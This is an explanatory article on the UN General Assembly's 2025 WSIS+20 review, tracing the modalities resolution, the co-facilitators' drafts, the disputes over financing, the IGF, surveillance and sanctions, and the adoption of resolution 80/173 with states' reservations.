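# The UN General Assembly's 2025 review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS+20)

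## The summit under review and the rules set for the 2025 review

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on the spread and governance of information and communications technologies, held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The name also refers to the UN process for carrying out the summit's decisions, which is the oldest UN framework for digital policy. The General Assembly reviewed that process after ten years, in 2015, and after twenty, in 2025. The second review, known as WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/80/173 by consensus.

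The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, proposed the summit in 1998, according to *WSIS+20 Process*, Digital Watch's history of WSIS and its reviews. Companies and civil society groups joined governments in the preparations, an arrangement the UN calls "multistakeholder". In Geneva, governments adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, which divides the work into eleven "action lines", including infrastructure, access to knowledge, training, security, media and ethics. In Tunis, they gave UN agencies the job of facilitating work on each line. The ITU facilitates infrastructure, for example, and UNESCO facilitates media. The action lines name fields of work rather than specific technologies, so governments could later argue over whether something new, such as artificial intelligence, needed its own line.

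### Two questions left open in 2005

The European Commission's *Towards a Global Partnership in the Information Society* (2006) recounts that the Geneva meeting left two large questions for Tunis: who should pay to close the "digital divide" between people with and without access to these technologies, and how the Internet should be governed. Governments agreed on wording for both in the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), but most of the disagreement remained.

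On financing, they accepted that market forces alone would not bring developing countries fully into the market for digital services, and that rural areas and small island states needed public finance. They also noted that donors were moving public money elsewhere as private investment grew. They recommended lower interconnection charges, better coordination among donors, debt relief where appropriate, and more voluntary contributions. The only new instrument they welcomed, a Digital Solidarity Fund, was also voluntary, and none of the financing paragraphs set an amount for any country to pay.

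The argument about governance was partly about the narrow technical question of who should control domain names and Internet addresses. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinated the domain name system under agreements with the United States government, and some other governments wanted a larger say. The Tunis Agenda contains support for both positions. Paragraph 35 describes policy authority over Internet-related public issues as "the sovereign right of States", and paragraph 68 gives all governments an equal role. But paragraph 55 recognises that the existing arrangements, with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, had worked well.

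This compromise produced two processes. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society discuss Internet policy. It can make recommendations "where appropriate", but it has no oversight power and its work is not binding. The other process, "enhanced cooperation", was supposed to let governments carry out their roles in international Internet policy "on an equal footing", but it excluded technical operations. The Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006, but governments never defined what it would involve.

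One respondent to a later UN working group, in answers published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, thought the omission was deliberate, so that the phrase would placate governments that wanted more control without committing the United States to anything in particular. This is one participant's hostile reading of motives, but it fits the record since 2005 fairly well. The IGF has met every year since 2006, and the Assembly extended its mandate by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015. Two working groups on enhanced cooperation, in 2013–14 and 2016–18, could not agree on recommendations. Governments that had wanted a larger role therefore had a grievance to bring to each review. The United Nations' *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides* shows that both questions were still in dispute when ministers met in December 2025.

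### The 2015 review and the Global Digital Compact

The Tunis Agenda provided for a review in 2015, which ended with a high-level meeting of the General Assembly on 15 and 16 December and with resolution 70/125. In the resolution, the Assembly largely reaffirmed the existing framework, renewed the IGF's mandate, ordered the second working group on enhanced cooperation and asked for another high-level meeting in 2025. The IGF's new mandate also ran out in 2025. Digital Watch points out that the Assembly had not expressly assigned the forum's renewal to the 2025 meeting, though there was no other obvious place to decide it.

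The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) monitors progress between reviews. It assists the Economic and Social Council, the 54-member body that oversees follow-up to the summit across the UN system. Each year the Secretary-General reports to the commission, the commission drafts a resolution for the Council, and the Assembly draws on the Council's text for its own annual resolution on digital technology and development. For the twenty-year review, the commission also had to produce a longer report on progress since the summit.

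In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation that also called for two UN bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a governance dialogue. The Compact covers much of the same ground as the WSIS texts and has its own high-level review in the Assembly. In paragraph 68, governments promised to build on the IGF and the WSIS Forum, the annual gathering on the action lines, and invited the 2025 review to identify how these could help carry out the Compact. The WSIS negotiators still had to solve the hard problem of how to avoid two sets of meetings and reports on the same subjects.

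*Everything you need to know about the WSIS+20 Review (updated)* (2025), an explainer by Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation working on digital rights, attributes delays in setting up the review to the need to align it with the Compact.

### How the Assembly settled the rules

A review of this kind begins with a "modalities resolution", in which the Assembly sets the dates, the stages and who may take part. In resolution 79/194 of 19 December 2024, the Assembly gave itself until the end of March 2025 to finish the one for WSIS+20. It also invited its President to appoint two co-facilitators, ambassadors who would hold open consultations among governments on the text. ICANN's *Appointment of Co-Facilitators for WSIS+20 Modalities Review* (2025), a mailing-list message, reproduces the relevant paragraph, which also provides for "the input and participation of the stakeholders".

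Philemon Yang of Cameroon, then President of the Assembly, appointed Erastus Lokaale of Kenya and Rytis Paulauskas of Lithuania as co-facilitators on 20 January 2025. Yang (2025) asked them to ensure "the meaningful engagement of all relevant stakeholders". Delegations received their first full draft, or zero draft, on 7 February. The accompanying timetable, in ITU's *Letter from President of the General Assembly on the co-facilitators letter* (2025), set a presentation for 14 February and three readings, the last on 13 March.

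Delegations did not need the last reading, because the draft passed a silence procedure. Lokaale and Paulauskas (2025) announced this on 10 March and thanked delegations for "their collective restraint in not opening the zero draft". Under a silence procedure, the people in charge of a text circulate it with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed unless a state objects in time. An objection, known as "breaking silence", normally sends the text back to negotiation. The ambassadors from Finland and Tunisia who settled the rules for the 2015 review had used the same procedure. Their letter of 30 June 2014, circulated by the General Assembly's President, gave delegations until 4 p.m. on 3 July to object (UN General Assembly, 2014).

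Governments kept the 2015 modalities for the 2025 review, as Veni (2025) reported on an ICANN list the next day, and nobody tried to improve them. The G77 and China, the group through which developing countries negotiate at the UN, called the result a "technical rollover" and credited the flexibility of its partners. A rollover was sensible because any government that reopened, say, the paragraph on stakeholders would have invited others to seek the opposite changes, with three weeks left before the deadline.

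The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/277 without a vote, but UN documents give different dates for the adoption. The library entry for the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly of the implementation* (2025) lists 25 March for the Assembly's action and 27 March for the document. The preamble to the review's final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), dates the adoption to 27 March, the date printed on the resolution. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, since Iraq delivered G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) "at the adoption" on 25 March.

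### What the rules required

The UN General Assembly's final text divided the review into three parts. Governments were to negotiate an outcome document, drawing on submissions from states and on the CSTD's report. Meanwhile, the President of the Assembly was to organise "informal interactive consultations" to collect stakeholders' views. A high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December 2025 was then to adopt the document, and the President, after consulting member states, was to invite stakeholders to speak there. The Assembly was to take stock of progress, identify gaps and areas needing continued attention, and address challenges including the digital divide.

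Only one operative provision changed between the February draft and the adopted version. The draft had the President appointing the next pair of co-facilitators "in May 2025"; the final text has "in 2025". An earlier marked-up working copy of the UN General Assembly's modalities text (2025) included an added recital welcoming the Summit of the Future and another tying the review to the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. Neither recital is in the February draft or the final resolution. The resolution also does not mention the Global Digital Compact or artificial intelligence, so the negotiators began without any instruction on how to fit WSIS and the Compact together.

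The new rules differ mostly in their dates from those for the 2015 review, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly of the implementation* (2014). The Assembly named the exact days of the high-level meeting, whereas the earlier text gave only "December 2015". It also replaced references to the Millennium Development Goals with references to their successors, the Sustainable Development Goals, and added a line on the WSIS Forum. The paragraphs on stakeholders are identical.

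However, the same wording gave people outside government less of a say in 2025 than in 2015. In *A call to action for an inclusive WSIS+20 Review* (2025), Global Partners Digital explained that the ten-year review had followed several years of preparation, including an open consultation process run by the ITU. Outsiders had therefore given much of their input before the Assembly approved the 2015 modalities. No such process preceded WSIS+20. The organisation also feared that governments would model the review on the Global Digital Compact talks, which it thought had failed to engage people outside government.

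Its answer was a letter of 26 March 2025, the day after the adoption, which it sent with 111 other organisations and 54 individual experts. The signatories of Global Partners Digital's *Five-Point Plan for an Inclusive WSIS+20 Review* (2025) ranged from the digital rights group Access Now to the Wikimedia Foundation and companies that run national domain registries. They did not ask the Assembly to change the resolution. They asked the officials in charge to read it generously, by

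- publishing a timetable within seven days of appointing the new co-facilitators, and giving stakeholders at least seven days for written comments;
- taking comments at every stage of drafting and explaining what had become of them;
- streaming government-only negotiations live, with transcripts afterwards;
- alternating governments and other speakers in consultations;
- keeping closed-door talks to the final stage.

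Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20 Five-Point Plan Follow-up* (2025), of 29 May, went further and asked that stakeholders be able to observe every meeting, in person and online, and have dedicated slots to speak during the negotiations. Resolution 79/277 neither required nor forbade these measures. The Assembly had set no number of consultations, no notice period and no duty to answer comments, so access depended on what the President, the co-facilitators and the member states would allow.

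### The co-facilitators of the review

The appointments to settle the rules and to lead the review were separate. In February, Global Partners Digital reported that Kenya and Lithuania were expected to continue, but only Kenya did. The UN General Assembly's *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session*, the President's list of appointments, shows that Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania began leading the review on 23 April 2025. It lists Lokaale under his middle name, Ekitela. The President informed member states in a revised letter on 24 April.

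The Assembly elects a new President for each annual session, and the high-level meeting fell in the session that opened in September. Yang's successor, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, therefore had to renew the ambassadors' mandate, and she reappointed both on 16 September (Baerbock, 2025).

Co-facilitators have power because they write the text, call the meetings, choose which proposals go into the next version and decide when to try a silence procedure. The co-facilitators from Finland and Tunisia, who drafted the earlier rules in 2014, told delegations that they could not include every proposal and had aimed for a balance. A government that dislikes a paragraph must either persuade the co-facilitators to change it or object to the whole text.

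The co-facilitators cannot adopt anything or overrule a state. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a Swiss guide to the Assembly's procedures, explains that even the President who appoints them has no vote and very little formal power, and relies on moral authority and the ability to bring states together. The Assembly itself can vote, with one vote for each of its 193 members and a simple majority for most questions. But the modalities called for an "intergovernmentally agreed" document, and the G77 had said at the outset that it wanted consensus. Because consensus was the aim, a single state could hold up the text by objecting, and its leverage would grow as the December date approached.

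States that object to particular passages can record their reservations without blocking consensus. They let the text pass without a vote and then deliver a statement called an explanation of position. Argentina did this on 17 December 2025, distancing itself from the 2030 Agenda, according to Digital Watch.

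## Consultations and drafts from June to early December 2025

Suela Janina and Ekitela Lokaale began by publishing an outline, which they called an elements paper, on 20 June 2025. Five days later they presented it at the IGF's annual meeting in Norway, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators* (2025). The paper grouped contributions from UN bodies under themes such as digital divides, the digital economy, human rights and Internet governance. Lokaale told the audience that they wanted to build on twenty years of progress without reopening old controversies.

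Speakers in Norway most often asked for a permanent mandate for the IGF, with secure funding. Jordan Carter made this request on behalf of the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, whose members run parts of the Internet's infrastructure. Civil society speakers concentrated on human rights. Ellie McDonald of Global Partners Digital asked for clearer references to international human rights law, and Lucia Camacho, from a Latin American NGO, thought the paper was shifting from protecting rights towards punishment. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government proposed a joint roadmap for carrying out the WSIS decisions and the Global Digital Compact. Neil Wilson of the UK's foreign ministry objected to a separate section on data governance because a CSTD working group was already dealing with it.

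The co-facilitators held another online consultation in July. Digital Watch counted 66 speakers, including 32 from civil society and 15 from governments. Fiona Alexander of American University was disappointed that only 15 per cent of the 91 scheduled speakers were from governments. The EU, Russia, Brazil, India and the United Kingdom all took part, but nobody spoke for the United States government or for the G77 as a group, so the session revealed little about what either would demand in the negotiations.

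Most speakers agreed on the permanent IGF and on grounding the text in human rights law, but they disagreed about markets. The International Chamber of Commerce wanted legal stability and free movement of data across borders. The Tech Global Institute, a civil society group, wanted levies on digital monopolies to pay for public digital systems in developing countries. FIAN, which campaigns for the right to food, argued that urging technology companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights had not worked, and that states should regulate the companies and punish offenders. India complained that a few countries and firms controlled chip manufacturing and high-performance computing.

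Governments also disagreed about how much of the earlier debate to reopen. Paul Blaker of the UK's technology ministry asked the co-facilitators to leave the phrase "enhanced cooperation" alone and reuse wording from the Compact. Brazil wanted the joint roadmap too, and suggested renaming the IGF the "Digital Governance Forum".

### The zero draft of 29 August

The first full draft came out about two weeks late. In their covering letter, Lokaale and Janina (2025) told the Assembly's President that they had drawn on the elements paper, written submissions, the consultations and the CSTD's twenty-year report. The draft, reproduced in ITU's *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), has 148 numbered paragraphs.

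The co-facilitators included the proposals that most speakers had supported. They made the IGF a permanent UN forum (paragraph 115) and asked the UN Group on the Information Society, through which UN agencies coordinate their WSIS work, to write the joint roadmap (paragraph 142). They also named the main human rights treaties and asked the UN human rights office to take part in work on every action line.

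The co-facilitators were more cautious on the disputed points. They kept a section on data governance despite the UK's objection, but used it mostly to reaffirm the Compact and mention the CSTD working group. They repeated the summit's wording on enhanced cooperation and recalled the second failed working group, without defining the term or proposing a third group. Paragraph 35 called for efforts "to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power", which partly addressed India's complaint. But the co-facilitators did not take up the levy, and they still only asked companies to apply the Guiding Principles.

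### The October comments and Rev1

Governments and stakeholders sent more than ninety written comments. The co-facilitators heard from them again on 13 and 14 October, in two online sessions that replaced the New York meetings they had announced. *Informal Virtual Consultations with Member States and Other Stakeholders* (2025), a summary by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), which served as secretariat, groups the requests by theme.

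Many speakers wanted the next draft to recognise the IGF's national, regional and youth offshoots. Several also wanted it to mention the NETmundial+10 guidelines, which came from an April 2024 meeting in São Paulo and describe how governments and other groups can reach decisions together. Some proposed weakening or deleting paragraph 35, on market power. Human rights speakers asked for mandatory impact assessments, and youth speakers asked for a Youth Advisory Council.

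Governments then negotiated among themselves, in talks scheduled for 16 to 21 October. The first revised draft, Rev1, followed on 7 November. Lokaale and Janina added the NETmundial+10 guidelines, the youth forums and a mention of young people as stakeholders. They kept the sentence on market power but left out the impact assessments and the youth council. They also inserted language from the original summit against unilateral measures that breach international law and hinder development, which particularly interests countries under sanctions.

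Rev1 had 125 paragraphs, 23 fewer than the zero draft. Giacomo Mazzone, of an IGF network on Internet access, said afterwards that stakeholders had heard the text needed shortening. Many of the cuts removed repetition, but others changed the substance. The co-facilitators dropped the paragraph on electronic waste, including its call to comply with the Basel Convention, the treaty on shipments of hazardous waste. They also dropped the request for connectivity targets that distinguish between women and men, and most of a paragraph on online abuse.

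Rev1 dropped two passages from a paragraph in the zero draft's section on Internet governance. One was the closing sentence, which rejected "models of state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". The other was a reference to paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, where governments had claimed policy authority as their sovereign right. The co-facilitators, Lokaale and Janina, replaced both with a statement that Internet governance "must continue to be global and multistakeholder in nature". Each side lost its sharpest language, which looks like a deliberate trade, though the co-facilitators did not describe it as one.

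### The Sounding Board and the closed talks

Stakeholders had one other way to contribute to the drafting, through the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, a group of volunteers who advised the co-facilitators. Joyce Chen of APNIC, which distributes Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, said that the board's members had spent "countless days and nights" on the work and had tried to make sure views from every region were heard. Tony Oweke, a Kenyan diplomat who worked with Lokaale, called the board an asset to the co-facilitators throughout. Chen asked for the board to be mentioned in the next draft, but it was not.

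The board could advise on the text without attending the intergovernmental negotiations. Resolution 79/277 gave no one outside government a right to observe them, and the talks produced no public reports. William Drake of Columbia University complained in November that stakeholders were "making short statements to each other", with no way of knowing which governments were listening. He said that during the preparations for Tunis, people like him had often been able to sit with government representatives and work through problems.

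His complaint is serious because consultation and negotiation were separate. A speaker could persuade the co-facilitators to add a sentence, then find it removed after a closed session and never learn who had objected or why.

### The November consultation and Rev2

Drake was speaking at the online consultation of 14 November, a week after Rev1 came out. UN DESA's transcript shows that Oweke and Enian Lamce chaired it for the ambassadors and that each speaker had three minutes. The only government speakers were from Bangladesh, Cuba and the Italian digital agency. Again, neither the United States nor the G77 as a group spoke.

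Business and the technical community were fairly satisfied with the draft. The International Chamber of Commerce saw "substantive progress", and Rosalía Morales, for the technical community coalition, called the draft practical and constructive. Both welcomed the permanent IGF and the NETmundial+10 guidelines. Their objections were narrow. ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, objected to the new phrase "critical Internet infrastructure", which had no agreed definition and could affect talks elsewhere in the UN. ICANN also wanted the text to warn specifically against fragmentation of the Internet's architecture, because the architecture keeps the network running.

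Qusai AlShatty, from Kuwait's private sector, objected that the guidelines had not come from WSIS or the IGF, and thought that those two processes had enough experience of their own to cite. AlShatty also saw no need for a separate process on enhanced cooperation, because governments already cooperated through the ITU, ICANN's governmental committee and regional bodies.

The harshest criticism came from civil society. Marina Meira, for the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition based in developing countries, called Rev1 a "regression" on human rights and equity. The Association for Progressive Communications, a member of that coalition, called the text a strong draft but shared the concern that states' legal obligations had become weaker. Women's rights groups asked for the passages on online violence and the separate figures for women to be restored.

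Cuba's objections were mostly about development. Juan Fernández of its communications ministry wanted a stronger condemnation of sanctions and more concrete commitments on finance. The organisers had to play a recording of his statement because, he said, sanctions prevented him from accessing the platform. Bangladesh also wanted firmer financial commitments.

UN agencies had their own interests to defend. The co-facilitators had asked the Secretary-General to make the UN Group on the Information Society more agile and efficient. UNESCO, one of the group's leaders, said this implied undeserved criticism, and the ITU, its permanent secretariat, stressed that the group already worked well. Alexander suspected the request was another attempt to move digital policy to an office in New York.

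The UN General Assembly's second revision, Rev2, of 3 December, shows whose requests had got through:

| Request in November | Result in Rev2 |
|---|---|
| Restore the paragraph on electronic waste | Restored, without the Basel Convention |
| Restore the paragraph on online abuse | Restored in full |
| Delete "critical Internet infrastructure" | Deleted |
| Mention the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group | Added |
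| Restore connectivity targets that distinguish women from men | Not restored |
| Reject state-controlled Internet architectures | Not restored |
| Drop the request to make the UN agencies' group more efficient | Request kept |

The co-facilitators also updated the text with newer ITU statistics. The estimated share of the world's population using the Internet in 2025 rose from 67 to 74 per cent between the drafts, while the estimate for low-income countries fell from 26.5 to 23 per cent. They overlooked a statement that a third of humanity was offline, which remained in Rev2 although the new global estimate implied about a quarter.

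By then only two weeks remained before the high-level meeting. Rev2 had 127 paragraphs and kept most of Rev1's wording. The co-facilitators had added detail on how the UN would run and pay for the permanent IGF, which gave governments a new subject to dispute.

### How the human rights text changed

The paragraphs on surveillance went through more reversals than most. In paragraph 89 of the zero draft, Lokaale and Janina expressed "deep concern" about technologies that make surveillance easier. They called on states to use targeted surveillance tools only in line with legality, necessity and proportionality, and to make remedies available to victims. Those three principles are the usual test in human rights law for restricting a right. The restriction must have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim, and go no further than that aim requires.

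In Rev1, the co-facilitators deleted the whole paragraph. They also removed the three principles from a separate paragraph on the limits states may place on rights in general. That second cut saved about ten words, so the need for a shorter text cannot explain it. They also dropped the request that states refrain from unlawful surveillance and online censorship. Rev1 mentioned surveillance only in a paragraph about journalists.

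The wording on Internet shutdowns, by contrast, became slightly firmer. The zero draft listed shutdowns among the "undue restrictions" that states should avoid, which left room to argue that some were justified. In Rev1, the co-facilitators removed that qualification and asked states to refrain from shutdowns.

On 14 November, Meira, Italy's digital agency and the Global Network Initiative, which works on responsible business conduct, all asked for the surveillance language to be restored. Rev2 then included only a call on surveillance companies to respect human rights and did not mention the governments that buy and use their products. In paragraph 74 of Rev3, the draft of 11 December, the co-facilitators restored the call on states to observe the three principles and provide remedies.

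The restored text covered surveillance technologies in general, while the zero draft had covered only targeted ones. It was also based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have joined it. In July the UK had asked for human rights language based on that covenant. But "deep concern" had become "concern", and the general paragraph on limits to rights still lacked the three principles. The drafting also looks hurried. The call on surveillance companies now appeared in two nearby paragraphs, and a stray "and" in the sentence addressed to states remained in the next draft.

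Rev3 removed "human rights defenders" from the list of people who need protection, which still included journalists, media workers and "other civil society actors". That last phrase arguably still covers defenders, but without the explicit term, a government can more easily deny that the phrase includes critics it does not regard as legitimate civil society. Rev3 also shortened the list of human rights treaties to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and "other relevant human rights treaties".

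Rev1 removed a description of the UN human rights office's advisory service. The co-facilitators still "acknowledged" the office's advice on technology through Rev3. In the last change, the United Nations (2025) draft of 13 December, Rev4, replaced "acknowledged" with "notes", which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

| | Zero draft | Rev1 | Rev2 | Rev3 | Rev4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
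| Limits on states' use of surveillance technology | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three principles for restricting rights in general | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "Human rights defenders" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full list of human rights treaties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights office's advice | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Noted |

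## The last week of negotiation and the adoption

Governments began their final talks on 9 December 2025, a week before the high-level meeting. They met at UN headquarters in New York, worked from Rev2 and did not let non-governmental groups attend, even as silent observers. The fullest public account is *WSIS+20*, published on CircleID by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor of Internet policy and former ICANN board member. He strongly supports the multistakeholder model, and his account of the closed sessions is probably second-hand.

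Other sources support the outline. EuroDIG (2025), a European forum on Internet governance, lists informal meetings on Rev2 from 9 to 11 December. Afnic, France's national domain registry, describes the same sequence of failed drafts, though it may have relied on Kleinwächter. The dates on the drafts are also consistent with this sequence.

### How two drafts failed

Most delegations seemed fairly satisfied with Rev2 when they arrived, according to CircleID, but the mood worsened as they went through its 20 pages line by line. By Thursday 11 December, most of the 127 paragraphs were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

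Lokaale and Janina responded with Rev3, which they circulated under the silence procedure. The draft is marked 8 p.m. on 11 December, and according to Kleinwächter, delegations met again at 3 p.m. the next day. They therefore had at most 19 hours to read a complete text and consult their capitals. A handful of governments broke silence and challenged 55 paragraphs by Kleinwächter's count, though Afnic mentions only "several dozen". The United States announced that it could not support the document, and Kleinwächter thought the review was close to collapse. His count of Rev3's numbered paragraphs is slightly wrong, as he gives 127 and the draft has 126.

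American support had been in doubt since April, when the United States voted against a WSIS resolution in the CSTD. CircleID reports that after Rev3, the United States indicated it would probably call a vote on the outcome document. A group of leading US technology organisations then wrote to ask the State Department to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach.

The co-facilitators had already loosened the text's ties to the Global Digital Compact. In the preamble to Rev2, governments "reaffirmed" the Compact, but in Rev3 they only welcomed the summit that had adopted it. Rev3 also dropped a request for the CSTD to review how well WSIS and the Compact were aligned. These cuts match objections that the United States later put on record, but public sources don't show who asked for the changes. The co-facilitators also eased the pressure on UNESCO and the ITU somewhat by inviting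 the UN agencies' group to improve its own efficiency, instead of asking the Secretary-General to ensure that it did.

Over the weekend, Lokaale and Janina negotiated separately with the governments that had broken silence. They produced Rev4, dated Saturday 13 December, but several governments opposed that too. Baerbock, the Assembly's President, then stepped in and worked out a final compromise overnight. Delegations received it on Tuesday morning, as the high-level meeting opened, and it became draft resolution A/80/L.41.

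### Who should pay

Financing was one of the two questions governments had left open in 2005. According to CircleID, the G77 would not accept a text without a task force on financing digital development, while the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom opposed a new independent institution. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that the United States opposed any new financing mechanism, while the EU concentrated on making better use of existing ones.

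The zero draft did not propose a task force. Rev1 raised the possibility of one under the Secretary-General. Paragraph 66 of Rev2 invited the Secretary-General to "consider" setting it up, with development banks and other stakeholders involved, and to report to the Assembly in 2026. Rev3 instead gave the job to the ITU, which was to set up an "internal" task force with other UN agencies and report to the CSTD in 2027. Paragraph 67 of the final resolution kept that wording almost unchanged.

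The G77 gained a firmer request, since Rev2 had asked the Secretary-General only to consider a task force. Governments also asked for "concrete recommendations" and invited the task force to monitor financial commitments. The opponents kept the work within existing UN agencies and budgets, and secured a later deadline and a less prominent audience. As in Tunis, no country pledged a specific sum.

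Kleinwächter called this a reasonable compromise but a very weak proposal, because the ITU's development arm has analysed the same gaps for more than 30 years. According to Global Partners Digital, the Association for Progressive Communications complained that the arrangement left out essential expertise from other stakeholders. This is a serious weakness because companies and development banks finance most of these networks, and an internal UN body can study their practices but cannot commit their money.

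### A permanent forum and a place for governments

No government challenged the decision to make the IGF permanent, according to CircleID, and it remained in every draft. In Rev2 and Rev3, the co-facilitators also asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the IGF from "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions", but they removed that phrase in Rev4. In the final resolution, governments asked for a funding proposal during the Assembly session that ran until September 2026, but did not specify who should pay.

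The harder argument was about the role of governments in the forum. According to Kleinwächter, Russia and some developing countries wanted a governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF rejected this because an independent track would have changed the forum's multistakeholder character. Kleinwächter saw the proposal as an attempt to introduce "enhanced cooperation" indirectly.

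The paragraph on participation changed in each of the last three texts:

| Text | Request to the IGF |
|---|---|
| Rev2, paragraph 102 | Strengthen the engagement of governments and others from developing countries |
| Rev3, paragraph 101 | Consider a segment for dialogue between governments and other groups, and report on progress |
| Rev4, paragraph 101 | Work on establishing a segment for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders |
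| Final resolution, paragraph 101 | Work on establishing and facilitating a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part |

Rev4 came closest to what the G77 wanted. The co-facilitators had moved from considering a segment to establishing one, with governments as its main participants. Baerbock's text kept the dialogue but dropped the word "segment". In UN meetings, a segment is a distinct part of the programme, usually with its own agenda, whereas a single IGF session could satisfy a request for a dialogue. None of the four versions authorised governments to negotiate recommendations.

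The result is vague enough for both sides to claim success. CCIA (2025), a trade association of computer and communications companies, welcomed the resolution for "rejecting efforts to shift global internet policy toward more centralized control". That overstates the result, because governments can still use paragraph 101 to argue for a substantial dialogue of their own. Global Partners Digital more cautiously leaves open whether the dialogue will add anything to the IGF's existing track for parliamentarians.

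Governments went no further on enhanced cooperation than the zero draft had. Iran's ambassador, Iravani (2025), complained in *Ambassador's Statement* that the IGF had no decision-making mandate and that governments had made little progress on the enhanced cooperation promised in Tunis.

### Sanctions

The co-facilitators also weakened the text on sanctions at a late stage. The drafts up to and including Rev3 kept the summit's language against "any unilateral measure", with its reference to the well-being of people in the affected countries. Rev4 narrowed this to "unilateral economic measures" and removed that reference. The new wording became paragraph 52 of the resolution.

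Both versions cover only measures that are "not in accordance with international law", so a government that considers its own sanctions lawful can say that the paragraph does not apply to it. The main disagreement remained unresolved. On 17 December the United States described economic sanctions as lawful and effective, and Ukraine called them a legitimate tool of foreign policy. Iran wanted a mechanism to deal with the effects of sanctions, and the G77 said that general wording did not address the harm sanctions did to developing countries' access to technology.

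### What changed in the President's text

Baerbock changed the substance of Rev4 in only two places. These were the passage on the dialogue among governments and paragraph 57, which lists online harms that governments should counter. The UN General Assembly's final text drops "misinformation and disinformation" from that list but keeps hate speech, cyberbullying and child sexual abuse.

Despite the deletion, governments still promise in paragraph 78 to cooperate against misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. But both changes went against the G77, which had wanted a clearer approach to disinformation as well as the segment for governments. The United States and Argentina objected to any reference to disinformation.

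Surprisingly, two small changes were enough to save a text that several governments had just rejected. Those governments may have had only a few objections left, or they may have decided they could not keep fighting the text when ministers were already arriving. The long list of reservations they made the next day suggests the latter.

### The high-level meeting and the adoption

Baerbock opened the meeting on 16 December by describing the summit's original vision as unfinished, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025). Guy Ryder, a UN Under-Secretary-General, said that 93 per cent of the world's population was now within reach of a 4G signal but that serious problems remained. Stakeholders organised 34 side events in New York and online from 15 to 17 December.

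Stakeholders also had three minutes each to speak in the Assembly, but by then it was too late to influence the text. IT for Change, an NGO, called for levies on technology companies to help pay for digital infrastructure, an idea the co-facilitators had not taken up in the summer. The Internet Society welcomed the permanent IGF.

The United States did not speak on Tuesday or Wednesday morning. It spoke last in the debate on Wednesday afternoon and confirmed that it had not called for a vote. The chair then heard three more explanations of position and asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. Nobody objected, and the Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/173.

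This restraint could not be taken for granted. On the same day, a resolution on the rights of persons with disabilities passed by 176 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against, according to UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text*. Governments had earlier voted 81 to 77 to delete a reference to sexual orientation and gender identity from it. A vote on the WSIS text could have exposed similar divisions.

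Before the adoption, the Secretariat had to tell governments what the text would cost. According to the Digital Watch transcript, the requests concerning the IGF would need $1,429,100, excluding staff assessment, an internal UN levy on salaries:

| UN department or office | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Economic and Social Affairs, including six posts | $1,266,400 |
| General Assembly and Conference Management | $153,200 |
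| Global Communications | $5,500 |
| UN Office at Geneva | $4,000 |

The six posts are one director, three other professionals and two general service staff. The estimate appears to cover only 2026, because the Secretariat planned to present needs from 2027 onward in its regular budget proposals. The Secretariat also warned that it could carry out the work only if it had enough cash. It gave no estimate for the next review, in 2035, because governments had not yet decided what form that meeting would take.

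### What governments refused to endorse

Several reservations concern omissions from the text. The G77 and India had wanted governments to recognise the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle, best known from climate negotiations, holds that all countries share a problem but richer ones should do more about it. India called the omission a "dangerous precedent" and promised to oppose any repetition.

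The main reservations in the Digital Watch transcript, checked against the resolution's paragraph numbers, are as follows:

| State or group | Main reservations |
|---|---|
| United States | References to the Compact, disinformation, hate speech, climate change, gender and the right to development; criticism of sanctions |
| G77 and China | No differentiated responsibilities; weak wording on finance, sanctions, disinformation and the dialogue among governments |
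| India | No differentiated responsibilities; weak commitments on finance; too little on the role of states and the misuse of online anonymity |
| Russia | "Information integrity" (paragraphs 77 and 78); a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| Iran | The human rights section; gender and sexual health (11, 38 and 79); weak wording on sanctions and enhanced cooperation |
| Saudi Arabia | Gender-based violence and sexual health (11, 38 and 79); the undefined term "community networks" (27 and 64) |
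| Argentina | The 2030 Agenda, the Compact, gender, disinformation and hate speech |
| Israel | "Countries and territories under foreign occupation" (5) |
| Ukraine | Sanctions (52) |

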